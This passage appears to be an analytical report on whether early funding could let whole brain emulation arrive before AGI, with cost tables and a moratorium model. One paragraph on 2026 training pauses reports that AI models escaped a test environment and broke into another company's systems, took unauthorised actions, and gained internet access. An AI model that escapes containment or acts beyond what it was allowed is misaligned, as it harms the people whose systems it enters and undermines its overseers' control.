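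Forethought also recommends building tests, because developers compete on them and AI systems can train against them automatically. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, Anders Sandberg proposes a test for brain scanning that he calls the "neural pretty printer". Researchers would take an artificial neural network that performs a known computation, convert it into realistic model neurons, fold these into a three-dimensional shape like brain tissue, and simulate a microscope scanning it. They would then try to recover the original network from the simulated scan. Because they would know the right answer, they could try thousands of scanning methods without using animals. But the simulated tissue would contain only the biology its designers thought to include, so the test could not reveal anything they had missed.

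Computing power could make the largest difference. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches human experts, 1 per cent of the AI researchers a leading company could run would number at least 10,000, more than 20 times the number of people now working on emulation. By then, though, AGI would be very close or already here.

Special efforts of this kind mostly speed up the work that AI would soon speed up anyway. In the same dialogue, davidad ranks image analysis as the easiest of emulation's tasks for AI to accelerate, followed by modelling, smarter use of microscopes, microscope design, and finally planning how to manufacture, repair and replace the microscopes. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) similarly argues that later automation might make today's work trivial to repeat.

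Getting tools early also helps only modestly. Suppose emulation research speeds up by 22 per cent a year, as AI research does in the example. If supporters always got each tool a year early, researchers would finish about 12 years of work before AGI instead of 10. To finish all 40 years of work, they would need every tool nearly seven years early, which is longer than the 5.5 years left before AGI.

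Some tools would also help AI. Software that traces neurons is of little use to an AI company, but a system that can plan neuroscience experiments might plan machine learning experiments too. Forethought accepts that automating research in one area could spill over into others, and counts any resulting acceleration of AI as a drawback. A major advantage of this approach is that nobody needs permission to pursue it, so a foundation can pay for a dataset without first persuading AI companies or governments to do anything.

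### Starting the slow work now

If later AI will redo most of the analysis, it makes sense to spend money now on work that AI can't easily speed up. Forethought recommends investing in areas that will be slow to automate, including "experiments on biological time-scales". This reduces the work left when better tools arrive. In the example, if the steps that can't be shortened must be done in sequence and take five years in total, researchers must start them within six months to have any chance of finishing before AGI.

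In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, davidad was asked what he would start in his first week with $1 billion, and he listed mostly physical projects. He would fund teams to label the proteins in neurons' membranes, grow small clusters of human brain cells for testing, build an X-ray beamline for brain imaging, and design robotic assembly lines for microscopes. The proteins come first because they determine how a neuron responds to its inputs, and he was about 70 per cent confident that they would be an obstacle.

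Early work on the proteins could greatly reduce the cost of a human scan. If researchers have to see the proteins directly, davidad calculates that a ten-year scan would need about 600,000 light microscopes costing $120 billion. If they can predict the proteins from each neuron's shape, X-rays might be enough, using 300 beamlines costing $3 billion. The X-ray figure assumes that engineers can make the method ten times faster, and according to the sceptical memo from 2026, X-rays will probably never be fast enough. Researchers could test whether shape predicts the proteins by examining samples from each brain area, long before anyone had to choose between light microscopes and X-rays.

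*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* assumes that AGI comes first and estimates how much sooner emulation would follow if someone invested an extra $100 million in it beforehand. The estimate multiplies the time that the whole field's early work would save by the share of that work the $100 million would fund.

| AGI arrives in | Other spending on emulation before AGI | Share funded by the extra $100 million | Time saved by the whole field | Time saved by the $100 million |
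|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $100 million | 50% | 0.5 months | 0.25 months |
| 5 years | $250 million | 30% | 1 month | 0.3 months |
| 10 years | $600 million | 15% | 2 months | 0.3 months |
| 20 years | $3 billion | 3% | 3 months | 0.1 months |

The result is never more than about nine days. It changes little across the first three rows because a longer wait gives the field more time to produce something useful but makes the $100 million a smaller share of the total.

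The guesses in the fourth column determine the result. They are low because the memo assumes that after AGI, only the work of finding out how neurons respond and learn will limit the pace. If so, researchers could scan mice and build microscopes during that work, and doing either in advance would save no time. But in the memo's timetable, testing on mice starts after the neuron experiments have produced results and includes the weeks needed to scan at least one mouse brain. Either that scan has to wait for those results, in which case having a suitable one ready could save more than nine days, or the timetable is too long.

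Microscopes might cause a delay too. In the memo's fastest case, the neuron experiments take three months, which leaves very little time to build the 64,000 microscopes for a three-month human scan. Buying them in advance would not solve this, because at $175,000–250,000 each, $100 million would buy fewer than 600, less than 1 per cent of the total. The money might do more if it were spent on a factory design and agreements with parts suppliers.

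Avoiding a mistake could save the most time. If a mouse emulation failed because the scan had missed an important molecule, each new attempt would take weeks or months, according to the memo. If early experiments had a one in three chance of preventing a two-month repeat, that alone would save an average of 0.67 months, more than twice the memo's figure.

But a mouse scan made today is useful only if it happens to record the right molecules, and researchers won't know which those are until they understand how neurons learn. The memo therefore rates research on learning as the most valuable early investment, but also the least likely to succeed, because almost nobody works on it and it may need AI that is close to AGI.

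On a fair reading, $100 million might save a month or two if spent on the right experiments, and the nine days given in the memo if not. Neither saving would put emulation ahead of AGI, because it would come after AGI had arrived. The time saved would matter only if something then stopped AI from advancing further.

### Slowing AI

Slowing AI gives emulation researchers more time. In the example, they need another 4.5 years at four times today's pace to finish the remaining 18 years of work. A pause in training new models would suit them well because they could keep using existing AI tools.

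AI companies paused work several times in 2026, but never for long. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped some training after its models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Its largest planned runs stayed on hold for longer, while smaller ones continued. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic also paused some work after its models took unauthorised actions, and had resumed most of it by the start of September. Later that month, OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. It restarted 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

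Amodei announced the longest delay on 30 November, when he said Anthropic would put off pre-training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted stronger safeguards first, and may extend the pause if they are not ready by January. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller research continues and will make up some of the lost time.

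OpenAI's two pauses and Anthropic's delay total 67 days. Even if each had delayed AGI by its full length, emulation researchers in the example would have gained only about nine months of the 18 years of work they lack. The actual delay is smaller, because one company's pause does not stop the others.

Amodei's first essay on slowing down appeared in September, and Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within hours. But even if a slowdown gave emulation researchers an extra year or two, they would complete only another four to eight years of work, which is less than half of what they need.

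The proposals from late November could do more, because they would last. Amodei suggested a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). This would directly slow the feedback loop in AI research, and proportionally more as the loop speeds up. A three-month pause would lengthen a nine-month development cycle by a third, but it would make a one-month cycle four times as long. For emulation, however, the total delay matters, and a delay of 4.5 years would require at least 18 pauses of 90 days.

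Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed a shared limit on how much smarter than people AI may become, with companies proving that their safeguards work before they cross each threshold. Such a limit might help emulation more than an early pause would, because neuroscientists could use very capable AI while the limit held. By the memo's estimate, they would then need six months to something over a year to emulate a person, so an extra year or two might be enough if it came after AGI rather than before. Emulation would still come after AGI, but it could arrive before machines far more capable than people.

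### How much is a faster emulation worth during a moratorium?

The memo models this situation as a global moratorium on further AI development that could collapse at any time. Let *h* be the chance per month that it collapses, and suppose that this chance never changes. The probability that the moratorium lasts *T* months is then e^(−*hT*). If emulation takes *T* months to build, and early investment saves a short time Δ, the investment matters only if the moratorium collapses within that short interval. The chance of this is approximately

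*h*Δe^(−*hT*)

The gain is small if the moratorium is very fragile, because it collapses long before emulation is ready, or very stable, because it lasts long enough anyway. The gain is greatest when *h* = 1/*T*, which means the moratorium lasts on average as long as emulation takes to build. The formula then gives Δ/(e*T*), or 0.9 per cent if Δ = 0.3 months and *T* = 12 months.

| Average length of the moratorium | Chance that it lasts 12 months | Gain from saving 0.3 months |
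|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2% | 0.2 percentage points |
| 12 months | 37% | 0.9 percentage points |
| 24 months | 61% | 0.8 percentage points |
| 60 months | 82% | 0.4 percentage points |

The gain is roughly proportional to the time saved, so if careful early work saved two months instead of 0.3, the maximum would be about 6 per cent.

The maximum also assumes that the moratorium is equally likely to collapse in any month, but real agreements often have review dates or depend on elections. If people expected this one to end between months 6 and 18, with each date equally likely, saving 0.3 months would raise the chance of finishing in time by 2.5 percentage points. So the gain could exceed the "under 1 per cent" maximum, though it would still be small.

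In this model, doubling the moratorium's average length from 12 months to 24 raises the chance that emulation is ready in time from 37 to 61 per cent. That increase is about 26 times the largest increase from $100 million of early investment, so anyone who wants emulation to arrive during a moratorium should probably work on the moratorium first.

Keeping a slowdown in place would be very hard. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that a company that stopped alone would lose ground to rivals that continued. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to support an international system for slowing development. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, list competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and President Trump's opposition among the obstacles.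 Axios reports that by early December, 11 weeks after Amodei's first essay, there were no new laws and no real enforcement. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford to follow but small ones cannot.

To arrive first, emulation would also need an unusual moratorium, in which governments let laboratories use powerful AI for neuroscience but prevent anyone from using it to improve AI. Inspectors might struggle to tell the two uses apart when both kinds of research run on the same chips.

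### Choosing neuroscience that helps AI less

Funders can also try to reduce the spillover from neuroscience to AI (φ in the earlier equations) by applying Byrnes's distinction between wiring maps and the brain's learning algorithms. Grants for staining tissue, building microscopes or mapping the hypothalamus should help emulation without giving AI developers much they can use, but discovering how the cortex learns could help those developers a great deal.

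In his comment on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, Byrnes applies this to funding decisions. If someone proposed emulation research without giving details, he would tentatively guess that it was harmful and ask what they planned to do.

If the spillover is as small as the memo estimates, careful selection achieves little, because even eliminating the spillover would barely help emulation keep up. If partial emulations would greatly help AI developers, selection matters much more, but mainly because it avoids making AGI arrive sooner. Selection alone completes none of the work that emulation still needs.

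A funder who followed Byrnes would also put off the research that emulation most needs. According to the memo, the main bottleneck is the rules of learning, so the early research that would save emulation the most time is also the most useful to AI developers. Funders could pay for maps and microscopes now and leave research on learning until last, but then the slowest step would still remain to be done when AGI arrived. This order would make more sense during a moratorium, because AI developers would be less free to use what neuroscientists discovered.

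### Is emulation-first worth funding?

The memo concludes that investing in emulation before AGI is probably not cost-effective. Its author estimates a 10 per cent chance that emulations would be useful for safety in principle and, if so, a 10 per cent chance that politics would permit a moratorium. If both conditions hold, the author assumes that having emulations in time would reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe by 10 percentage points. The author considers 0.3 per cent a realistic chance that the early investment makes the difference. Multiplying these figures gives a reduction in risk of about three in a million for $100 million.

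According to the memo, a donation of $10 million might still be worthwhile because it would save 0.15 months, half as much as $100 million would. But the memo's own method of dividing the savings in proportion to spending gives less than 0.05 months. The first $10 million is an especially good investment only if the donor can pick unusually valuable projects, such as the test of whether a neuron's shape predicts its proteins.

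Supporters of emulation can accept most of this arithmetic and still disagree with the conclusion, because in the memo, emulation has value only if AGI comes first and a moratorium follows. They can also hope that AGI takes decades, and Koene recommends emulation research as a hedge in case it does. Schons thinks human-scale emulation is possible within our lifetime if neuroscience becomes more like an industry, and davidad thinks his plan might work before 2040 with unlimited funding.

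A small chance of success in such a world could outweigh the total benefit estimated in the memo. Suppose $100 million raised the chance of emulation arriving before AGI by a tenth of a percentage point. With the memo's figures for how likely emulations are to be useful and how much they would reduce risk, the benefit would be ten in a million, about three times the memo's total. Nobody knows whether the true effect is that large, and it would be smaller if slow progress in AI tools were the reason AGI came late.

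A donor who waits to see whether AI progress stalls before funding emulation as a hedge may find that the field is too small to expand quickly. According to the memo, it could not absorb a billion dollars without years of hiring, training and building laboratories. Modest funding now would train people who could lead a larger programme if AGI turned out to be decades away or governments agreed to a lasting limit on AI. It would do very little for emulation if AGI arrived within five years.
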